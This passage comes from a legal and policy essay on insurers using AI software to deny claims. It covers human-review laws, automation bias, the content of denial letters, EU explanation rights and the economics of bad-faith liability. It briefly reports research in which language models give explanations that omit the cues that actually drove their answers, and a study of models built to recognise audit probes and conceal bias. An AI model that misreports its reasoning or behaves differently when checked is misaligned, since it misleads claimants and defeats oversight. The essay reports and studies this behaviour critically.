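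A language model that reads the whole file comes closest to doing what the duty requires. It can read every page, reread them when a new letter arrives, and compare the damage with every clause in the policy, including the one that might have covered Laura's floor. But under comment i an insurer is expected to seek facts, and reading the file will not turn up a fact that nobody put in it. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* shows how much an omission can matter. In its test, a language model assessed requests for operations that rebuild the head or neck with tissue from the forearm. The model recommended the operation far more often when the request included the surgeon's opinion that it would give better results. A careful doctor who found no reason for the operation in the file might telephone the surgeon, but a program that simply refused would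 deny the patient coverage because the request lacked a sentence.

The same result should worry insurers, because a persuasive sentence could win approval for an operation that the patient doesn't need. Under comment i, an insurer may take into account that claimants have no duty to be even-handed.

An insurer could have its program request missing records before anyone considers a refusal, but few seem to do this. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, said in August 2026 that systems able to act by themselves were mostly in early pilots, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026).

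### What the law requires of human reviewers

The clearest federal rules apply to Medicare Advantage. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar plans from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores individual circumstances. A health professional must review every denial based on medical necessity. Under the guidance, for example, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but it may not stop paying because of the prediction alone.

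Several states have passed laws for the health insurance they regulate:

- California already reserved medical refusals for licensed clinicians, the rule that two of the Cigna patients relied on. Since January 2025, software must also take account of the patient's own history and may not rely solely on data about a group.
- Nebraska's 2025 law forbids insurers to make an algorithm the "sole basis" for such a refusal.
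- Texas, also in 2025, barred automated systems from making one "wholly or partly". Its insurance commissioner can inspect the systems at any time.
- Washington's law, signed in March 2026, lets software approve prior authorization but requires a health professional's review before a denial.

The difference between "sole" and "partly" could decide a case. Suppose a program summarises a file and recommends denying the claim, and a doctor agrees. In Nebraska the insurer can argue that the doctor's judgement was a second basis for the denial. In Texas the patient can argue that the program made part of the decision, though the insurer will reply that it only gave advice.

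These laws leave out most of the people in this debate. None of the four state laws protects a homeowner with a burst pipe. KFF notes that the laws generally cover medical necessity but not, for instance, whether a plan excludes a treatment altogether. Most workers with health insurance from an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, which ERISA exempts from most state insurance law. The federal Labor Department can act for these workers. It accused one large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without individual review, and the case ended with a fund to compensate patients.

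She gets a little more from the AI bulletin that NAIC adopted in December 2023, which applies to every kind of insurance that states regulate. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. Regulators who adopt it expect insurers to have written controls and expect decisions involving AI to comply with existing law, including the rules on unfair claims practices. They can also ask how an insurer tested its system. Colorado has gone further with a regulation that requires insurers to examine their algorithms for bias and other risks. The state first applied it to life insurers and in October 2025 extended it to car and health insurers, who had to comply fully by July 2026. The regulation still doesn't cover home insurers.

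NAIC has also considered a model law. It asked for comments in May 2025 and heard them that August, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. In 2026, though, its working group concentrated on a set of questions for regulators to ask insurers. Twelve states began testing the questions in March, and the group planned to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* says the questions are neither a new law nor a rating system.

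The life insurers' association wanted to leave out programs that do not make decisions by themselves. According to NAIC (2026) minutes, regulators refused because such programs still influence the people who decide. But an early draft, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, dealt mainly with how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, and what models and data are involved. The summary of later changes in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists new questions about explaining results and overseeing suppliers, but none about how staff review a denial.

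Federal preemption threatens some state AI laws, though probably not the rules on reviewers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave states their general powers to protect consumers. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's general AI Act wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May.

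Rozen and Shepardson (2026), in *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*, described a June draft that would stop states from regulating AI development. By late November the leading bill in Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It expressly keeps state rules for companies that use AI, including insurers that deny claims with a purchased program. An insurer that built its own program would have difficulty arguing that a rule about human review falls within any of those three areas.

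### How a court could tell review from a signature

Schwarcz observes that the state laws requiring a human reviewer give little guidance on how far that person may rely on a recommendation before the review becomes nominal. Insurers also volunteer little information. Imsirovic said that when he asks about oversight, companies most often tell him, usually in conversation, that a human is "in the loop", and that he had seen little documentation. He would ask whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. A court would need evidence to answer that question.

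Review time is the easiest part of an investigation to measure. The allegations against Cigna put the average at 1.2 seconds, and a jury needs no expert to see that nobody can assess a patient that quickly. But a compulsory minimum would be expensive. Five minutes for each of the 300,000 requests would have taken 25,000 hours, or about seventy doctors working full time for two months. They would have spent some of that time on denials that anyone could confirm in seconds, and a reviewer could meet the minimum by leaving a file open while doing something else.

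Records of which documents a reviewer opened are more useful, because they would show, for instance, that nobody looked at the plumber's report. But a doctor who opens only the program's summary knows only what the program selected. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They would require insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses every complex request without an AI summary or a recommended denial, even though this saves less time. Schwarcz similarly argues that a person who judges first is a better safeguard than one who checks a finished decision.

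Written reasons are weaker evidence of a reasonable investigation than they used to be, because a language model can generate a specific, fluent reason for any denial and a reviewer can simply sign it. Insurers may also require reviewers to justify overruling the program but not agreeing with it, which makes agreeing less work. Reviewers who had to write down their reasons before seeing the program's recommendation would not have this incentive to agree.

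Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to produce an example of a person challenging, changing or stopping a result. One example would show little about an insurer that refuses 54,000 claims a year. The share of refusals that reviewers reverse seems a better measure, but it is easy to misread. If 2,700 of the 54,000 refusals are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reverse 5 percent. A reviewer who reversed every twentieth refusal without reading it would have the same rate, but she would correct only about 135 of the 2,700 wrong refusals and pay some 2,565 claims that the insurer did not owe. A reversal rate near zero is suspicious, but it proves little unless an audit has shown how many refusals were wrong.

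An insurer could test its reviewers by adding refusals it knows are wrong to their queue and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted files, and the test covers only known kinds of mistake. Still, an insurer whose reviewers missed 47 of 50 could not honestly describe its refusals as reviewed. If it carried on regardless, the result would also be good evidence of recklessness.

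### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Mello and colleagues call the evidence on AI tools in insurance scarce. They draw their own conclusions from existing research and ethical assessments of tools used at Stanford's hospitals, as Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* explains, rather than from a trial. The best experiments come from other fields.

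In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. Unlike many claims reviewers, these radiologists were specialists who could examine the evidence directly.

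Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Adding a person helped where people were more accurate than the AI on their own. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so a reviewer probably adds accuracy on fewer decisions now.

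That strengthens the case for sending reviewers only the claims the program handles badly. In the running example, all 2,700 wrongful refusals are among the 4,500 refusals that involve pipes behind walls. Suppose reviewers notice 60 percent of wrongful refusals and mistakenly reverse 5 percent of correct ones.

| | No review | Review of all 54,000 refusals | Review of the 4,500 about hidden pipes |
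|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 2,700 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Claims paid that the insurer did not owe | 0 | 2,565 | 90 |
| All mistakes | 2,700 | 3,645 | 1,170 |

Reviewing every refusal leaves more mistakes than reviewing none. A legislature might reasonably accept that, because a wrongful refusal falls on one family, while the cost of a wrongful payment is spread over all the insurer's customers. But reviewing only the refusals involving hidden pipes helps just as many people with a twelfth of the work. Requiring human review of every refusal makes most sense when nobody knows where the program goes wrong, or when the purpose of review is fairness to the claimant rather than accuracy.

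A program's confidence may be a poor guide to its mistakes. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* simulated human checks on software that assigns billing codes to medical records, and scored errors by the money involved. Checking the 20 percent of records with the most money at stake cut the error score by 43 percent. Checking the 20 percent about which the program was least confident cut it by about 20 percent, no better than choosing records at random. The simulation appears to assume that people correct everything they check, and the evidence from radiologists suggests that they would not. Even so, the result gives insurers a reason to choose claims for review by what a mistake would cost the policyholder, or by what an audit has found.

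### Could it be unreasonable not to use a better program?

If software becomes better than adjusters at spotting valid claims, an insurer that doesn't use it may be failing to investigate properly. This applies Abbott's argument about human drivers to claims, and the usual authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal about two tugs. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. A forecast would have sent them into shelter, as it did other tugs on the route. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner at fault because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable.

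An insurer therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors also relied on adjusters. Abbott's test would still require the policyholder to prove that a suitable, affordable program existed. Mello and colleagues report that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are.

The argument for requiring insurers to use software is strongest for a program that only rechecks refusals. A language model that compared each refused loss with every clause in the policy might have found the one that could have covered Laura's floor, at very little cost. It would return such claims to a person and could not refuse any itself, so state laws on human review would not prohibit it. It's much harder to argue that an insurer must let software make the refusals, and several states forbid that in health insurance.

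The standard of fault would still matter. Once rechecking was cheap and had a good record, a Hawaii jury could find it unreasonable for an insurer not to do it. A Wisconsin homeowner would have to show that the insurer knew its adjusters were overlooking valid claims, or recklessly ignored the possibility. She would have a good chance in either state if the insurer already ran the program on claims it paid, to find money it did not owe, but had never tried it on claims it denied.

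## What explanation a refused claimant is owed

A policyholder usually sees only the denial letter, however well the insurer investigated her claim. A good letter tells her which clause and facts led to the denial, so that she can correct a mistake or stop spending money on a hopeless case. It also commits the insurer to a reason, which matters if she sues. In the United States, what the letter must contain depends on the kind of insurance, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules before insurers used programs that cannot provide reasons for their decisions.

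### What the letter must say

For home, car and individual health insurance, the duty to explain a denial comes from state law. Under NAIC's model claims act, an insurer that denies a claim or offers a compromise must promptly give "a reasonable and accurate explanation" of its basis. Many states keep an older wording that requires the insurer to relate its reasons to the policy and to the facts or the law. The California jury instruction reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 2337. Factors to Consider in Evaluating Insurer's Conduct* lets jurors count a missing explanation as a sign of unreasonable conduct, but not as enough to prove it. The California Department of Insurance's *Requirement for Insurers to Specify Policy or Contract Provisions* (2012) reminded health insurers that they must specify the policy provisions and the factual or legal basis for a denial.

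The word "accurate" in the model act could matter a good deal for automated claims, because a letter may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

Employer plans have more detailed duties. ERISA requires them to give specific reasons "in a manner calculated to be understood by the participant", in words quoted by the Labor Department's Employee Benefits Security Administration. The department's claims regulation, which appears in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, lists what a denial notice must contain:

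- the specific reasons and the plan provisions behind them;
- any further material that the claimant needs to supply, and why;
- how to appeal, and her right to sue if the appeal fails;
- in health plans, any internal rule, guideline or protocol that the plan relied on, or an offer of a free copy;
- for a medical refusal, the clinical judgement applied to her own circumstances, or an offer to explain it free.

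A list of mismatched codes, like the one Cigna's program uses, is plainly an internal rule. A plan could argue that a learned system's forecast is only a prediction, not an internal rule. The claimant has a better chance of getting the forecast by asking for every record "generated in the course of making the benefit determination", which includes records the plan did not rely on. Members of employer plans should therefore be able to obtain the kind of report that the Humana plaintiffs say their insurer withheld.

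Disability plans must also explain any disagreement with the claimant's own doctors, experts the plan consulted, or a Social Security finding that she is disabled. Before a disability plan rejects an appeal for a new reason, it must send her that reason and give her time to respond. A separate federal rule gives members of most employer health plans the same protection.

A claimant whose plan breaks these rules can go straight to court, although ERISA still limits her to the benefit and perhaps her legal fees. In a disability case, the court then gives the plan's decision no special weight. The regulation excuses trivial slips but not "a pattern or practice of violations". A plan that generates its letters automatically could lose that excuse, because an error in the template appears in every letter that uses it.

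Medicare Advantage plans must give specific reasons when they refuse to approve care. When a plan stops paying for a nursing home stay it has already approved, however, it only has to tell the patient, at least two days beforehand, when coverage ends and how to file a fast appeal. If she appeals, the plan must then send a detailed explanation with the coverage rule and the facts about her that it relied on. Patients who don't appeal are not owed this explanation, even when the plan based its decision on a forecast.

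### Telling people that software was involved

None of these rules expressly requires an insurer to mention software, and Randall Rentsch says he did not learn what PxDx was until seven years after his refusal letter.

Several states now require some disclosure from health insurers, mostly in general terms. Nebraska's law requires them to tell the regulator, the doctors in their network, their members and the public if they use AI to review requests for care, according to Taft's *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that Utah will require similar disclosure from January 2027, along with published approval and denial figures. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), in force since October, requires insurers only to disclose their use of AI prominently in their "policies and procedures", so a letter refusing a patient's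 claim can omit that a program recommended the refusal.

Colorado has come closest to requiring an explanation of the individual decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, expressly covers "claims adjudication". If a program materially influences a decision against someone, the company must describe the decision and the program's part in it in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask for the program's name and the kinds of data it used, correct errors in the data, and request human review where that is commercially reasonable.

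The act then exempts most of the insurers that adjudicate claims. Health insurers are generally exempt because the federal health privacy law covers them. Other insurers count as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate law against discriminatory algorithms. The regulation under that law does not yet apply to home insurers, so it is unclear whether a Denver homeowner's insurer is exempt or owes her the notice. But the act lets the state's insurance commissioner write notice rules for insurers.

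The act also excludes tools that only summarise or draft material for a person, and the "communication of decisions" from the decisions it regulates. It therefore seems to cover a program that scores a claim but not a language model that only writes the decision letter.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) sets a useful standard for the reasons a company must give. A company could not just cite its "internal standards or policies". If a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a tenant learns that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of damaging property. Other examples require less, such as telling an applicant that the decision rested on her "health condition information", which would hardly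 help her find a mistake.

The department issued a revised draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time to comply. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber wanted that promise written into the rules. The argument over fault has therefore reached the duty to explain. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, but insurance is not among the decisions they list.

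### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone. It allows them if a contract requires them or the person consents, but she can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 15 she can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

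The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer might not pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

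A refusal may count as an automated decision even if a person at the insurer signed it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. Judge Drozd similarly read the Cigna plans to mean that a doctor who merely pushes the button has not made a decision.

The rules on fault are also different in Europe. In another 2023 case, the court held that a person claiming compensation under the GDPR must prove that a breach harmed her, but not that the company was at fault. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not at fault, and the seriousness of its fault does not affect the amount of compensation.

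Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to systems listed as high-risk. These include systems used to decide eligibility for public benefits, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but not those used to handle home insurance claims. The rules for high-risk systems on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before then.

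### What a learned system can supply

A rules-based program can report which rule the claim failed, and that is the actual reason for the refusal. A learned system needs a further method to explain a refusal, and engineers mostly use one of three.

One method divides the score among the facts that went into it. Suppose a program gives an average water claim a 30 percent chance of being a slow leak. Given only photographs that show staining, it estimates 60 percent. Given only the fact that the pipe is old, it estimates 50 percent, and given both facts, 90 percent. The staining adds 30 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, an average of 35. The pipe's age adds 20 or 30, an average of 25. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the whole rise of 60 points, and an insurer could use them to tell the homeowner that the staining counted more than the pipe's age.

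That would be true of the program but might not tell her anything about her pipe. The company can also deliberately make the method mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built programs that discriminated by race but appeared to rely on harmless information when two popular explanation methods examined them. The programs recognised the artificial test cases that these methods generate and behaved differently on them.

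The second method, which the EU court mentioned, is to report what change would have altered the result. Without the staining, the program in the example would have returned 50 percent, below the 70 percent at which its insurer begins to question a claim. Anyone with access to the program can check this by running it again. This method is also more useful to a claimant, provided the change is something she can dispute. She may be able to show that the stain came from an old spill, but learning that a newer pipe would have helped is no use to her.

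The third method is to have a language model write the reasons. The result reads much more like an adjuster's letter, so it is the easiest to mistake for an account of how the claim was decided.

### Are the written reasons the real ones?

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) asked two early models questions that included a cue towards a particular answer, such as a user's guess. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers in their explanations. Of 426 such explanations that the researchers reviewed, only one mentioned the cue.

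Newer models that reason at length before answering give more revealing explanations on this test, but still unreliable ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent.

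Planted hints may exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions without planted hints, such as whether one thing was bigger than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes to both and justifies each answer must be inventing at least one of its reasons. GPT-4o-mini did something like this on 13 percent of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on only 0.04 percent when allowed to reason first. Better models may therefore give much better reasons on ordinary questions, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

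People also invent reasons for their decisions. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. The law has always accepted letters from adjusters who may have decided on a hunch, so it would be odd to require software to give a perfectly accurate account of how it reached a decision.

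The more serious problem for claims is that the program that writes the letter may not be the one that made the decision. If an image classifier scores the photographs and a language model then drafts the refusal, the language model has no access to how the classifier reached its score and can only search the file for something that would justify the result.

### When the reason comes after the decision

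Suppose the classifier gives the homeowner's photographs a score of 90 and the insurer decides to refuse the claim. A minute later, a language model finds some rust in the corner of one photograph and cites it in the letter, though the rust had no effect on the classifier's score.

Comment g of section 20A bars an insurer from defending a denial with facts it became aware of only afterwards, but this gives her limited help. The American Law Institute lets the insurer use any facts it uncovered during its investigation, and the rust was in the file all along. The comment restricts later facts but does not mention later reasons, so the insurer can probably rely on the rust even though it played no part in the decision. Her best reply is that nobody at the company was "aware" of the rust until the program found it, which again raises the question of whether a company is aware of everything on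 its computers.

The rule on later facts applies only to denials, so an insurer that merely delayed payment may use what it learned afterwards. If a plumber's visit after the refusal proves that the leak was slow, the claimant still loses under comment h. Comment g therefore matters mainly when the claim was valid but later evidence made it look doubtful.

Other rules restrict a change of reason more directly. In an 1877 railway case, the US Supreme Court wrote that someone who gives a reason for his conduct cannot "mend his hold" by changing that reason once litigation has begun. Some states still apply this rule to insurers, though many courts won't let it create coverage that the policy excludes. In *Collier v. Lincoln Life* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a judge could not uphold a refusal of disability benefits for reasons that the plan had not given the claimant. These rules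 hold the insurer to the reason it gave but do not require that reason to be true.

The standard of fault still matters here, but less than usual. In Honolulu a jury could treat an invented reason as unreasonable conduct. In Milwaukee the homeowner would need evidence of what somebody knew. She may have some, because a person set up the system to decide first and find reasons afterwards. That person knew the letters did not give the real grounds, but may not have known the refusals were groundless, which is what *Anderson* requires. Still, a jury might well infer that a company indifferent to its true reasons was also indifferent to whether those reasons were good.

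She would also have to prove harm. She might have paid a plumber $300 to show that the rust was harmless, when the score had depended on the staining, or she might have believed the letter and given up. Money spent answering the wrong reason seems a fair example of the "other harm" in comment h.

That leaves refusals for which nobody can give a reason. Such a refusal can still have a reasonable basis. Adjusters rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain, because the tests have a good record. In the running example, three-fifths of the program's refusals involving pipes behind walls are wrong, however well they are explained, and all its other refusals are right, even when nobody can explain them. If the insurer had tested the program and knew this, the score alone would give it a reasonable basis for the other refusals but not for those about hidden pipes.

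But such an insurer can still explain the refusal by telling her that the program classed the damage as a slow leak and how often the program is right about claims like hers. She can then answer with evidence about her own pipe. An insurer that can give neither the facts about the pipe nor the program's accuracy record has nothing to show a jury. If its staff send the refusal knowing that, a Wisconsin court could reasonably call the refusal reckless.

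### One letter, written twice

The homeowner's insurer might write to her like this:

> We have completed our review of your claim. Based on our internal guidelines and the information provided, this loss is not covered under the terms of your policy. Please refer to your policy for details.

She cannot tell from this which clause applied, what the insurer thinks happened to the pipe, or whether anyone looked. An insurer that had investigated properly could send her this instead:

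> We are refusing your claim for the water damage to your kitchen on 3 March. You can challenge this decision. Your policy covers water that escapes suddenly from a pipe (page 8, paragraph 2) but not a leak that goes on for weeks or months (page 14, paragraph 5). We believe yours was a slow leak. Our plumber, Ana Ruiz, came on 10 March and found a pinhole under the sink with a thick mineral crust around it, and rot in the boards below. In her opinion both take months to form. You told us the floor was dry the day before, but she says water can collect under tiles without showing. We also used a computer program, LeakCheck 3.2, which rated your photographs 90 out of 100 for a slow leak, mainly because of the staining. We send a plumber whenever the rating is above 70, because the program makes mistakes, especially about pipes behind walls. Tom Hale, who made this decision, read the plumber's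 report before he saw the rating. We will look again if you send us a water bill that shows normal use in February, or another plumber's opinion that the pipe failed suddenly. If that opinion changes our decision, we will refund the plumber's fee. You have 180 days to ask for a review by someone who took no part in this decision. We will send you Ms Ruiz's report and the program's output free if you ask. You can also complain to the state insurance department or go to court.

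Much of this comes from the ERISA list, and the paragraph about the program follows Colorado's draft rules. No state requires a home insurer to provide all of it. Producing it would cost little because a language model could draft it from the plumber's report and the adjuster's notes, as long as Mr Hale checked that it gave his reasons.

If nobody had visited the house, an accurate letter would have to say that a program rated her photographs 90 out of 100 and that the company did not inspect the pipe. Few insurers would want to send such a letter. If a manager read an accurate draft and sent the vague version instead, the homeowner would have much of the proof of knowledge she needs in Milwaukee.

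## What the threat of liability does to payments, fraud and premiums

An insurer has little financial reason to send the accurate letter, or to check its refusals more carefully, unless wrongful refusals cost it money. Defenders of the stricter standard of fault accept this, but they expect heavy liability to make insurers pay doubtful claims and raise everyone's premiums. Economists have tested parts of both predictions, mostly on car insurance claims decided by people rather than software before 1998.

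### What happened to car insurance payments

The data come from the Insurance Research Council, a nonprofit that surveys American car insurers about once a decade. The studies use claims by people injured by uninsured drivers. The victim's own insurer pays these claims, so they count as first-party insurance, and the two sides can easily disagree about pain and medical bills.

Browne, Pryor and Puelz (2004), in *The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions*, studied claims that more than 60 insurers closed in 1992. Fifteen of the states in the data did not let policyholders sue for bad faith. After allowing for the seriousness of the injury, the use of a lawyer and other differences, they found higher payments in the states that allowed these suits, both for economic losses and for noneconomic ones such as pain. To their surprise, the increase was larger for people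 without a lawyer.

Tennyson and Warfel estimated the effect using nearly 6,000 claims from 1997. Payments were 12.4 percent higher in states that treated bad faith as a tort, although people there had not claimed significantly more.

Both studies compared states at a single moment, so they cannot rule out that the states with the tort had always been more generous. Asmat and Tennyson (2014), in *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for “Bad Faith” Affect Insurance Settlements?*, used accidents in 42 states between 1972 and 1997 and the dates when states adopted the tort. Settlements still rose with tort liability, insurers underpaid fewer claims, and the effect showed little sign of fading. These results are the strongest evidence that insurers respond to the threat of liability.

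These economists measured payments, not premiums. If an insurer spent two-thirds of its premiums on claims and all its payments rose by 12.4 percent, premiums would have to rise by about 8 percent. Applying that figure to home or health insurance would require better evidence.

### Fairer payments or padded claims?

Tennyson and Warfel suspect that insurers in tort states pay claims they should challenge. They compared how insurers handled claims in tort states and other states, and how often the claims had features that investigators associate with fraud.

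| Share of paid claims | Tort states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer asked for an examination by its own choice of doctor | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| Insurer's own staff audited the medical treatment and bills | 33.2% | 22.9% |
| Police reported from the scene | 79.2% | 84.8% |
| No visible injury at the scene | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Worst injury was a sprain | 69.1% | 60.7% |

Insurers in tort states did more routine paperwork but much less of the investigation that might offend customers, and the claims they paid looked more suspicious. Some of those claims may have been honest, since a genuine sprain also leaves no visible injury, and insurers that feared lawsuits may have stopped refusing them. An examination by the insurer's doctor can expose fraud or wear down an honest claimant.

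Policyholders in tort states did not claim more for similar injuries than policyholders elsewhere, which is some evidence that they were not padding their bills. That comparison would not detect an invented sprain, though. The increase was also larger for people without lawyers, who were probably the least able to fight a low offer. This suggests that some of the money went to people whom insurers had been underpaying.

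The survey also left out every claim on which the insurer paid nothing, and those refusals matter most here. If the tort leads insurers to pay something on claims they would otherwise have refused, those claims appear in the tort states' figures, while similar claims are missing from the other states' figures. The two sets of figures would then cover different kinds of claims. To settle the question, someone would have to review a sample of files, including the refusals, and decide what each claim was worth, as the federal inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

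### Does the standard of fault matter, or the size of the damages?

These studies provide very little evidence on how the effects of negligence and recklessness standards differ. Tennyson and Warfel grouped states by whether they allowed unlimited punitive damages in bad faith suits, which put California and Wisconsin in the same group despite their different fault standards. They also compared states that use the negligence standard with states that allow no private suit, and found much the same patterns, but a legislature choosing between negligence and recklessness needs a comparison of those two standards.

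A paper written for an insurers' association criticised Minnesota's 2008 statute, which requires knowledge or reckless disregard, and preferred a 2007 Maryland law that requires only unreasonable conduct. Maryland's law caps damages at the policy limit, restricts legal fees to a third of the actual damages and allows no punitive damages. The preference suggests more concern about damages than about the fault standard.

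Asmat and Tennyson (2016) come closer to the question of fault in *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure*, which examines lawsuits. In 1977, 33 percent of the suits in tort states went to trial, against 8 percent elsewhere. By 1997, the figures were 3 percent in tort states and 13 percent elsewhere. There were few trials (about 23 in tort states in the 1977 survey and three in the 1997 one), but the pattern remained after Asmat and Tennyson controlled for differences between the claims. They attribute it to uncertainty about new rules, which lets each side believe it will win, so fewer cases settle.

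The early surge in trials came from states that had adopted the tort by 1977, before Wisconsin's *Anderson* decision offered a stricter model. Several of them, including Alaska, Nevada and Oklahoma, are on Tennyson and Warfel's list of negligence states. The surge in those states had ended by the 1987 survey, so the novelty of the tort seems a better explanation for it than the negligence standard. Asmat and Tennyson add that courts were narrowing the tort in these years, and that nobody had yet separated the effect of that narrowing from the effect of the tort itself. A state that wrote a new rule of fault for software would probably see a burst of trials whichever standard it chose.

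### Florida since 2022

Florida comes closest to testing the standard, because its 2023 act provided that negligence alone is not bad faith. According to state regulator figures in Claims Journal's *Florida’s Share of US Claims Lawsuits Down to Nearly Half of 2020* (2026), Florida had about 9 percent of the country's homeowners' claims and more than 79 percent of the lawsuits over them in 2020. By 2025 it had about 5 percent of the claims and 41 percent of the lawsuits. A Florida claim was therefore about 38 times as likely to end in a lawsuit as a claim elsewhere in 2020, and about 13 times as likely in 2025. Over the same period, insurers based in the state went from an underwriting loss of almost $1.5 billion to a gain of more than $1.7 billion.

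Average home insurance rates in Florida rose by less than 1 percent in 2025 after double-digit increases, according to Rabb (2026), in *Floridians Saved Almost $3B on HO and Auto Premiums Last Year*. Since home rates did not fall, any saving on home cover in that headline must be relative to an estimate of what people would otherwise have paid. Florida's insurance commissioner, Yaworsky (2026), reported in *Florida’s Tort Reform* that by July 2026 insurers were asking the regulator for average cuts of 6.9 percent. However, liability rates for apartment buildings went up, according to Rabb (2026), in *Fla. Reforms Cut Property Premiums but Data Show Multifamily Liability Rates Up*.

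It is hard to attribute any of this to the change in the standard of fault, because too much else changed. The 2023 act also abolished one-way legal fees, under which a losing insurer paid the policyholder's lawyer but a losing policyholder did not pay the insurer's. In 2022, legislators had already restricted those fees for property claims and stopped homeowners from signing their claims over to contractors, who had been able to sue on them. Yaworsky lists inflation, storms and the cost of reinsurance among the causes of the earlier crisis.

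Lawsuits against Citizens, the state-backed insurer, have fallen steadily since 2022, and customers sued over only 5 percent of claims in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Sign of the Times* (2026). The timing suggests that legal fees explain the decline. If policyholders can't recover those fees, a lawyer's bill can use up most of a $10,000 claim, whatever they have to prove about the insurer's state of mind.

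A drop in lawsuits is good only if the suits no longer being filed lacked merit. Weiss Ratings, which grades insurers, found that Florida insurers closed about 40 percent of homeowners' claims without payment in 2022 and nearly 47 percent in 2024. Weiss also reports that lawsuits rose after the reforms, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's figures, though Weiss's comparison appears to end a year earlier. Claims closed without payment include losses smaller than the deductible, so a year with different storms can shift the figure. We would expect more refusals if suing had become harder, but also if insurers had stopped paying bad claims out of fear of being sued, and we cannot tell from the totals which happened.

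A cleaner test would need a state that changed only the standard of fault. Colorado does not qualify either, because its 2008 statute both lowered the standard and doubled the benefit.

### The one-sided gamble in numbers

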